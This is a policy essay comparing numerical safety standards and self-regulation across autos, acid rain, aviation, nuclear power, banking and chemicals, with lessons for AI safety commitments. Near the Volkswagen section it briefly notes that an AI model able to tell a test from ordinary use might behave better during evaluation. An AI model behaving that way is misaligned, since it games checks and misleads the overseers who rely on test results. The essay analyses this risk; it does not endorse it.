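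Capability tests are easier to standardize, but they don't measure risk directly. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators used as dials, which give a reading, and tin openers, which only show that somebody should look inside. Most current tests for dangerous capabilities are tin openers, like the quick biology tests that left Anthropic unsure how risky its models were. A company could still make an exact commitment around such a test, because the score would only have to trigger a review, not settle whether the model was safe. For example, the company could commit that if a model passes, an outside reviewer will receive access within ten days and publish a judgment within sixty.

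A company can also game a test score. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test on any one run, because the result varies with the prompts and settings. If the company runs the test five times and reports only the best result, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of reporting a pass, assuming the runs are independent. A result just under the limit, such as Grok 4.1 Thinking's under xAI's honesty rule, isn't evidence of this by itself. The ambulance inspectors could detect altered times because they had the records of thousands of calls, including the late ones. To check an AI company's score, an auditor would need the results of every run, including those the company didn't publish.

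## Statutory limits, licensing and measurement in other industries

Carmakers, power companies, aircraft manufacturers, nuclear operators and banks follow numerical standards that replaced a vague duty or no duty. These cases offer some evidence about where exact commitments come from and whether they improve safety. None of the standards worked perfectly, and several failed because the company being judged did much of the measuring.

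### Car exhaust

In 1965 Congress told federal officials to set emission standards for new cars while taking account of feasibility and cost. A manufacturer that said it couldn't do better could therefore cite the law in its support. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress wrote the required reductions into the statute. Starting with the 1975 model year, cars had to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models, and starting with the 1976 model year, 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models.

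Nobody yet knew how to mass-produce such a car. Equitable Growth (2016) calls the act probably the most famous US example of technology-forcing legislation, which sets a standard before industry has the means to meet it. The 90% figure came from estimates of how far emissions had to fall to make city air healthy, not from what engineers thought they could achieve.

Smog had been a problem for decades, and no single disaster forced the change. Millions of people had joined the first Earth Day that April, and President Nixon was competing with Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely election rival, to look tough on pollution. This competition, which Weaver would call jumping on the bandwagon, produced an exact rule.

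A car manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. To get one, it runs test cars through a fixed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory, and the EPA repeats some of the tests. The 1970 law allowed fines of up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation, which was more than most new cars cost.

The law also let the EPA suspend the standards for one year if manufacturers couldn't meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the hearings the agency held between 1972 and 1975 on whether to do so. A 1969 legal settlement had barred the carmakers from sharing research on emissions controls, so there was little shared knowledge of what was possible. The EPA first refused a suspension, then granted one in 1973 after losing in court, and further delays followed. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980 and the carbon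 monoxide limit in 1981, with some exceptions. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit, and new cars didn't have to meet the original figure until the mid-1990s.

Even the weaker interim limits were strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters, which break down pollutants in the exhaust. Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970. It gives much of the credit to California, which could set stricter limits than the rest of the country. Manheim (2023) argues in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* that the act changed how Congress legislates and thereby harmed environmental management and the running of the federal government. This could be true even if the act also made cars cleaner.

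In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and turned up the emission controls during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road with portable instruments. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion.

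Volkswagen faced an exact limit, an outside regulator and heavy penalties, but it could still cheat because its engineers knew what the test would look like. Tests of AI models have the same weakness, even if the developer doesn't deliberately cheat, because a model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test.

### Power plants and acid rain

Until 1990 the United States had no limit on the total sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit. The 1970 Clean Air Act set limits for new plants and left states to regulate old ones strictly enough to meet local air standards. Some companies met those standards by building taller chimneys, which sent the pollution to other states, where it fell as acid rain.

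After a decade of failed bills, Congress set a national cap in 1990. Power plants would eventually have to keep their combined emissions to about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level. The government issued tradable allowances, each covering one ton. The law set a precise limit on the total but let companies comply by installing filters, burning cleaner coal or buying allowances from someone else.

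Each plant has to measure its emissions continuously with instruments in its chimneys and send the hourly data to the EPA. If an instrument fails, the company has to fill the gap with substitute emissions figures, which get higher as more data goes missing, so it loses money by not measuring. AI companies usually have the opposite incentive, because unpublished test results can't embarrass them.

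The penalty was $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and the company also had to give up an equal number of later allowances. Suppose a plant emitted 10,000 tons but held only 9,500 allowances:

> Penalty: 500 × $2,000 = $1,000,000, plus 500 allowances from the following year
>
> Cost of buying the missing allowances at $150 each: 500 × $150 = $75,000

Allowances mostly sold for between $100 and $200 in the 1990s, so breaking the rule made no sense. The penalty also applied automatically, without officials having to prove negligence or decide how serious the breach was. That left little to argue about, and almost every plant complied.

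Power plants' emissions fell from nearly 16 million tons in 1990 to about 10 million in 2005. The evidence that the program caused much of this drop is unusually good. The program covered the 110 dirtiest plants from 1995 and most others only from 2000, and emissions from the first group fell sharply in 1995 while emissions from the rest did not.

Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, agree that the system performed well but attribute its low cost partly to the earlier deregulation of railroads, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from the western states. The allowance market collapsed because of court decisions and the regulations that followed them, not because of cheating. Companies that had invested in cutting emissions so they could sell their spare allowances were left with allowances worth almost nothing.

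### Aircraft

US law requires that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, interprets this as about one failure per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to British regulators who were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They reasoned roughly as follows:

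> Severe accidents from all causes: about 1 per million flight hours
>
> Share caused by aircraft systems: about 10%, or 1 per 10 million hours
>
> Shared equally among 100 possible catastrophic failures: 1 per billion hours for each

The regulators had found it impractical to add up the probabilities of every hazard, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each the same probability. The standard is therefore a convention built on rough estimates, but every manufacturer has to meet it. A new technology, rather than a crash, prompted the standard. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values.

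Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 30,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 900 million. But if one event, such as a fire, can disable both, that figure is far too low.

The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the number alone. It generally doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. It also doesn't accept a good calculation if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The number is non-binding guidance, and a manufacturer can propose another way to show that its design is safe.

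Manufacturers follow the guidance anyway because they can't sell an aircraft without a certificate. They have to prove that the design meets the standard, so missing evidence counts against them. Most AI safety frameworks reverse this burden by letting the company release a model unless its own staff conclude that the model is too dangerous.

The Boeing 737 MAX met the FAA's requirements on paper, but two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control feature called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor failed (Fortune, 2020). Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such an error in about four seconds (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*), although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in 2012.

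That assumption helped Boeing classify the failure as less than catastrophic. For normal flight, Boeing rated it "major", a category of failure that the FAA allows up to once per 100,000 flight hours, or 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic failure. The one-in-a-billion standard was exact, but Boeing avoided it through an earlier judgment about which standard applied. Similarly, if an AI company decides that its model is below a capability threshold, the safeguards for that threshold may not apply, however precisely the company has written them.

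Boeing employees had also done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, found the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the report took as proof that the system needed repair.

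After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. But no rule set the level of estimated risk at which an aircraft had to be grounded, and the FAA let the MAX keep flying until after the second crash. Regulators then grounded it, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to require clearer documentation of pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

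Flying has become far safer since the 1960s, but it is hard to say how much the one-in-a-billion standard contributed, because engines, navigation, pilot training and accident investigation all improved over the same period. The FAA says experience in service has shown that the resulting level of safety is acceptable, but there is no comparison group of similar airliners built without the standard.

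### Nuclear reactors

Since 1954, US law has required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" to the public, a phrase that Congress left undefined. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed for calculating the overall risk of a standard reactor until October 1975. A few people had proposed numerical limits before then. In 1973, for example, government staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation.

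In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within two months, the NRC's advisory committee recommended that the agency consider numerical safety goals. Two official inquiries also told the agency to explain more clearly how safe a reactor should be. The NRC proposed goals in 1982, began a trial of a revised version in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986.

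The final policy contains two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer. If other accidents kill 500 people per million each year, the first objective allows one death a year for every 2 million people living within a mile.

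The NRC dropped two other numbers from the 1983 version. One limited core melts to less than one per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and the other set how much it was worth spending to prevent a given dose of radiation. The NRC also proposed for further study that a "large release" of radioactive material, which it had not defined, should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. Staff spent years trying to define a large release and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would be far stricter than the health objectives.

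The goals were never license conditions. During the trial period, the NRC barred people from litigating them in its hearings. In 1990 it said risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The NRC therefore does not penalize an operator just because a plant misses a goal, although it can fine the operator or shut down the plant for violating the license.

The goals still affected binding decisions. The NRC can generally require an existing plant to make safety improvements beyond adequate protection only if they bring a "substantial increase" in protection and justify the cost. The agency never set a threshold for "substantial" in the rule, but its guidelines treat a reduction in core damage frequency of at least one per 10,000 reactor-years as clearly substantial. The NRC thus partly defined a vague legal term with a number it had dropped from the policy.

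No US power reactor has melted down since 1979, but this is weak evidence that plants meet even the core-melt benchmark. About 100 reactors running for 45 years give roughly 4,500 reactor-years. At the benchmark rate of one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.45 meltdowns. If the true rate were three times as high, we would expect 1.35, but there would still be a 26% chance of seeing none.

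Risk calculations can also change a great deal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The calculated accident risk at the newer plant, Watts Bar, was about 13 times that of its sister plant, but fell to twice that of its sister plant after some recalculation. A hard limit would have given an operator a strong reason to keep recalculating.

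The goals cover deaths but not contaminated land, partly because the NRC found losses from contamination hard to quantify. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan forced more than 100,000 people to leave their homes but caused few, if any, prompt radiation deaths.

The NRC is now under presidential orders to license reactors faster. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it finalized a separate rule that lets companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. Applicants must still show that they comply, and must identify any differences from the demonstration reactor that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A government can therefore make licensing faster without moving the burden of proof to the regulator.

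### Bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the part of its funding that can absorb losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. Until the 1980s, British and American supervisors mostly judged case by case whether a bank had enough capital. These judgments were hard to enforce. In 1983, a US appeals court found too little evidence to support the capital figure that a Texas bank had been ordered to reach, and threw out the order.

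By then Mexico and other countries had stopped paying their debts on time, which threatened several of the largest US banks. Congress responded in 1983 by telling regulators to set minimum capital levels and to seek similar rules abroad. American banks complained that strict rules at home would help their Japanese rivals, which operated with less capital.

In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard for bank capital and signaled that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Large international banks could hardly operate without access to New York and London, so other governments had good reason to join. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centers, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. It did not derive the figure from a model of bank losses. AI companies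 that cite competition as a reason for weaker safeguards face a similar problem. In banking, two governments solved it by controlling access to markets that every competitor needed.

Risk weights make the ratio depend on what a bank owns. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary corporate loans, which had a weight of 100%, but only $4 million for $100 million of home mortgages, which had a weight of 50%.

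Banks calculate their own capital ratios, and supervisors and auditors check them. The Basel agreement had no penalties, but a 1991 US law added nearly automatic ones. A bank below the minimum must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its capital falls to a critical level, regulators must generally take it over within 90 days.

Average capital ratios at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The agreement probably contributed, but investors had also become warier of weak banks after the debt crisis. A bank could also increase its ratio without raising capital by moving into assets with lower risk weights, or by choosing the riskiest loans within a category, since all corporate loans counted the same.

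Regulators tried to fix this by letting large banks use their own risk models, first for trading in 1996 and later for loans. The banks then had a reason to build models that reported low risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks' models systematically underestimated how many loans would default. The banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

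A bank could also meet the ratio and fail for another reason. In late June 2007 the British bank Northern Rock won approval to use its own models, and in July it announced a higher dividend because it would need less capital. In September it ran out of short-term funding, which the capital ratio didn't measure, and depositors queued to withdraw their money.

### The cases compared

| Case | Standard before | What forced the number | Who measures | Cost of a breach | How the number failed |
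|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 1970 | Limits set with regard to feasibility and cost | Public anger and political rivalry, then a statute | Manufacturer and EPA | Up to $10,000 per car, or no certificate | Late deadlines; Volkswagen's cheating |
| Power plants, 1990 | No national cap | Acid rain, then a statute | Monitors in each chimney | $2,000 per excess ton, automatically | Legal changes led the market to collapse |
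| Aircraft, 1960s | Safe design with no number | Certification of Concorde | Manufacturer, with FAA review | No certificate, or grounding | Boeing put a deadly failure in a milder category |
| Reactors, 1986 | "Adequate protection" | Three Mile Island and new methods | Operators and NRC, by calculation | None for missing the goals alone | Undefined "large release"; land left out |
| Banks, 1988 | Supervisors' judgment | Debt crisis, statute, US and British pressure | Banks, with supervisors' checks | In the US, growth limits or closure | Banks' models understated risk |

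The acid rain program had the best measurement and the least evasion. Its instruments recorded the pollution itself year-round, while the other regulators relied on a short test or a calculation. AI risk is much closer to the cases that depend on calculation, but some AI commitments concern things that instruments could record continuously, such as whether a training run has stopped.

### What produced the numbers

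Of the possible reasons governments adopt numerical limits, disasters have the weakest evidence. Three Mile Island clearly sped up the work on nuclear safety goals, but officials had suggested numbers years earlier. The aviation standard and the two emissions laws didn't follow a single disaster. A disaster can make a government act, but it doesn't determine whether the government sets a number or just uses stronger wording.

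The evidence for statutes is much stronger, at least for what happened after Congress passed them. Comparing plants that joined the acid rain program in 1995 with those that joined in 2000 comes close to an experiment. The 1970 car standards lack such a clean comparison, but carmakers adopted catalytic converters when the interim limits required them to, and had little commercial reason to do so earlier. It is harder to explain why Congress chose exact numbers, since public concern could have produced both the strict law and some of the later improvement.

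The evidence for licensing is moderate. Licensing explains why aircraft manufacturers do elaborate calculations to meet a figure that isn't legally binding, but every large manufacturer needs a certificate, so nobody can observe what an unlicensed one would do.

The availability of measurement methods also seems to affect whether regulators set numerical limits. Proposals for nuclear risk limits in 1967 and 1973 were not adopted, and the NRC adopted its goals only after a method for calculating risk existed. Three Mile Island came between the method and the goals, so this case can't separate the effect of the method from that of the accident. The car standards add a little evidence, because laboratories could measure exhaust before anyone knew how to clean it up sufficiently. A government can therefore set a limit before anyone knows how to meet it, as long as it can measure the result. That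 makes "we don't yet know how to build the safeguard" a weaker defense of vague AI commitments than "nobody can yet measure the risk".

### Whether any company offered the number first

Companies rarely proposed a strict numerical limit before a government had started to demand one. In 1970 Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, spoke in favor of the Clean Air Act. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Myers argued that buyers wouldn't choose to pay more for cleaner cars, so the government had to shape the market. He presented this as the industry's view, but it was support for a government standard, not a promise by any carmaker.

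The nuclear industry came closest. In July 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, and the reactor developer General Atomic presented numerical goals to the NRC's advisory committee, about four months before the committee sent the NRC its own proposal. But they did so more than a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and after the committee had called for such goals. The trade group also asked the NRC not to make the numbers a licensing condition for individual plants.

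Some of the industry's numbers would have protected it from further demands. The trade group proposed that plants should have to spend no more than $100 to prevent each unit of radiation exposure across the population, while the NRC later proposed $1,000. An upgrade that cost $5 million and prevented 10,000 units of exposure would cost $500 per unit, so the NRC's figure would have supported it and the industry's would have ruled it out. A number that a company volunteers may therefore limit its regulator rather than the company itself.

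### A licensed industry without a fixed number

Drug regulation kept a largely qualitative standard, unlike the previous cases, which all ended with a number. It had a disaster, a statute, licensing and good instruments, so those four conditions are not sufficient to produce a numerical standard. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. Clinical trials could measure both benefits and side effects.

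The law sets no general limit on how many patients a drug may harm. The Food and Drug Administration weighs risks against benefits, so it might approve a cancer drug with side effects it would not accept in a headache pill. A single limit for all drugs would either block useful treatments or allow needlessly dangerous ones.

Vague wording does less damage in drug licensing because the manufacturer doesn't decide what it means. The company has to submit its evidence to an outside body and can't sell the drug without that body's approval, which anyone can check. Where nobody can yet justify a numerical risk limit, an AI law could likewise keep the standard qualitative but have someone other than the developer decide whether it has been met.

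## Disclosure, industry self-regulation and court orders in other industries

Some governments have required companies to publish what they do, or let an industry regulate itself, without setting a limit on risk. Both approaches are tempting models for frontier AI because neither requires an official to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chemical companies and nuclear operators both tried self-regulation, with very different results. Dutch courts have also been asked to impose numerical targets that the government or a company didn't want.

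### Counting toxic releases after Bhopal

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A similar plant in West Virginia had a serious release the next year. According to the EPA, Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI). The law required factories to add up and report their releases but didn't limit how much they could release. The EPA published the figures.

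Under the Toxics Release Inventory's standard thresholds, a manufacturing plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and either made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. All plants reported in pounds, so journalists could rank them. More than 19,000 plants filed over 74,000 reports for 1987, according to the EPA (2015), which published the first national summary in June 1989. For 1988, plants reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds, according to the EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*.

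Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied how journalists and investors reacted to the June 1989 figures. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. For investors, Hamilton measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain. If a share that normally moves in line with the market rises 0.7% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −0.3%. Companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns and lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication.

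Exact public figures therefore cost companies money even though no regulator had called the figures too high. But $4.1 million is a small sum for a large chemical company, and a fall in its share price doesn't show that its managers then cut pollution.

Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, but it is unclear how much of this came from disclosure. No national record of toxic releases existed before the program, so nobody can check whether they were already falling. Congress also required new controls on hazardous air pollutants in 1990. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, notes that earlier evidence came mainly from share prices, which can't show what happened inside the plants. Public pressure also depends on someone publicizing the numbers. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, used data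 on 25,523 plants and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions.

The figures are open to doubt because the law lets plants estimate their releases rather than install monitors. A plant could report a reduction after changing only its estimation method. Plants also report how their output compares with the previous year's, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. The acid rain program's chimney monitors gave far better data. Still, the inventory was good enough for outsiders to test the chemical industry's claims about itself.

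### Responsible Care and its missing number

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so an accident at one company hurt the reputations of its rivals.

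The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes covered what companies should set up but not the results they should achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The industry association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, because it often restricts how competitors can punish each other.

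*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses why self-regulation programs can fail. Companies with poor records may join to hide them (adverse selection), and members may not do the work they committed to (moral hazard). Companies may also benefit from the industry's improved reputation without helping to improve it (free riding).

King and Lenox tested the program with inventory data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

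Members were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, which fits adverse selection. Their scores also improved 0.045 points a year more slowly, on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. In a separate comparison of total emissions, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by less than 2. The program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

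The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. A simple comparison makes the program look worse than it is if companies join because they struggle with pollution and want help, and better than it is if they were going to clean up anyway. To address this, they predicted membership from facts that should affect a company's decision to join but not the pollution at a given plant. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but wouldn't directly reduce pollution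 at its plant in Louisiana.

An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no clear average effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% fall in pollution per employee to a 12% rise. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-members' plants. The exact figure should be treated with caution because the results changed so much between versions, but neither version found that the program reduced pollution. Both also rely on the assumption that plants with the same owner don't share cleaner methods. If Dow used what it learned at a plant in New Jersey to clean up one in Louisiana, the comparison would be biased.

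The program did better on accidents. The same researchers estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction, though comparing matched plants gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100. Companies had their own reasons to take advice on accidents, since an accident can destroy a plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. Loose codes may therefore work reasonably well when a company already wants the result and mainly lacks know-how.

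### Outside certification without a target

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman said a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. The industry answered its critics by requiring members to get third-party certification from 2005.

Third-party certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members and non-members among 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents, though neither result rules out a small benefit.

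One likely reason is that a company can have a well-run management system and still pollute as much as before. An auditor who checks the system has no grounds to object unless the program also sets a target. The White House accord of 2026 has the same weakness.

Certification may also have come too late to add much. Quality Digest reports that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. The drop would be partly a success for the program if lawmakers copied it, but the studies don't establish that they did.

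### Nuclear operators, their insurer and the regulator

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident. Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all the operators.

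The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. INPO inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and a third were staff from other operators who joined for that inspection only. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them on site.

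Each site received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s.

The industry's mutual insurer also had access to the grades and charged less for sites with top grades. It required operators to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. No operator had ever left INPO, and one that did would have risked losing its coverage. A chemical company had less to lose by leaving its trade association. Nash, who compared trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without being members.

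INPO had the backing of the federal regulator, the NRC, and told it about serious problems at particular plants. The best-known case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems there in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) cites inattentive control room operators and the failure of managers to identify and correct the problem.

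In January 1988, Philadelphia Electric sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a letter in which the president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) described "serious performance problems" at one of its nuclear plants. Austin (1988), writing for the company, said in the cover note that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". An INPO panel also condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO's criticism mattered because the NRC had the legal power to close the plant, which INPO lacked.

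Over the following decades, the nuclear industry had fewer emergency shutdowns, and what the National Commission calls collective radiation accident rates fell sixfold. It is hard to say how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because every operator belonged, which left no non-members for comparison, and the NRC was also watching the industry more closely after Three Mile Island.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it, and has called some of its inspections too lenient. The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, has also hesitated to act. In 2001, its inspectors were worried enough about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to prepare a shutdown order. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports that senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances. Workers later found a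 football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel.

INPO also kept its grades from the public. Other operators, the insurer and the NRC could check a plant's performance, but everyone else had to trust the NRC. This secrecy may have made staff more candid with inspectors. An AI equivalent would involve the same tradeoff. AI companies also have more to hide from each other than nuclear operators, which faced little direct competition. An engineer from a rival AI company could learn a lot of valuable secrets during a five-week inspection.

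### Self-regulation without a regulator behind it

The National Commission also describes what happened when regulators let companies regulate themselves. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a voluntary program that left the largest investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices. Electricity companies persuaded the EPA to accept a voluntary plan for storing coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

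Oil companies relied on standards from their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the National Commission that these standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could easily meet. Government pledges on AI have a similar problem when every signatory has to accept the text. The problem was worse for oil because the government copied many of the association's standards into its own rules.

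These examples were chosen because they failed, and voluntary programs as a whole have a mixed record. Researchers disagree substantially about whether voluntary pollution programs work or are useless or even harmful (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013). The programs also differ in what they offer. In Mexico's Clean Industry Program, for example, companies that earn a certificate can delay inspections and possible fines (Vidovic and Khanna 2011). This gives companies a reason to accept a precise standard, an incentive that Responsible Care largely lacked.

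### Why Dutch courts set one number and rejected another

In June 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, had brought the case with about 900 citizens. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

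The judges took the 25% from the UN's climate science panel, which had reported in 2007 that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25% to 40% by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C. The Dutch government had accepted that range in international talks and had planned a 30% cut before lowering its target. The court chose the bottom of the range and let the government decide how to meet it.

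Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25% below the 1990 level. The government had closed a coal power station early to help meet the order, but the pandemic and a mild winter also reduced emissions, and the Netherlands might have missed the target without them. The order carried no automatic fine, but anyone could compare the national emissions figures with the court's 25% target.

In May 2021, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie, the same court ordered Shell to cut its net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce those.

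An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which a single company like Shell must cut them. The 45% was a global figure, and the right figure for one company depends on what it sells. If Shell sold gas to a power company that had been burning coal, for instance, Shell's emissions could rise while the world's fell. The court also reasoned that if Shell merely stopped reselling some fuel, other companies would sell it instead. Shell already had a 2030 target for the emissions from its own operations and seemed likely to meet it.

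Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025. The appeal ruling had left Shell with a duty to cut emissions but no numerical target, and many AI safety frameworks are similarly inexact. The two cases suggest that a court can turn a vague duty into an exact one if experts have already agreed on a figure that applies to the defendant. A court asked to set a risk limit for one AI company would have much less expert agreement to rely on, and the company could also argue, as Shell did, that competitors would take its place.

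### Which features mattered

| Program | Common measure | Who checked | Cost of falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Public, using companies' own estimates | Bad publicity and lower share prices | Reported releases fell, for uncertain reasons |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None for results | Each company checked itself | Expulsion, which was not used | No fall in pollution relative to non-members, but probably fewer accidents |
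| Responsible Care from 2005 | None for results | Outside certifier | Loss of certification | No detectable further effect |
| INPO | Grades from 1 to 5 | Staff from other operators | Peer pressure, higher premiums or a shutdown | Safety improved, but there was no comparison group |
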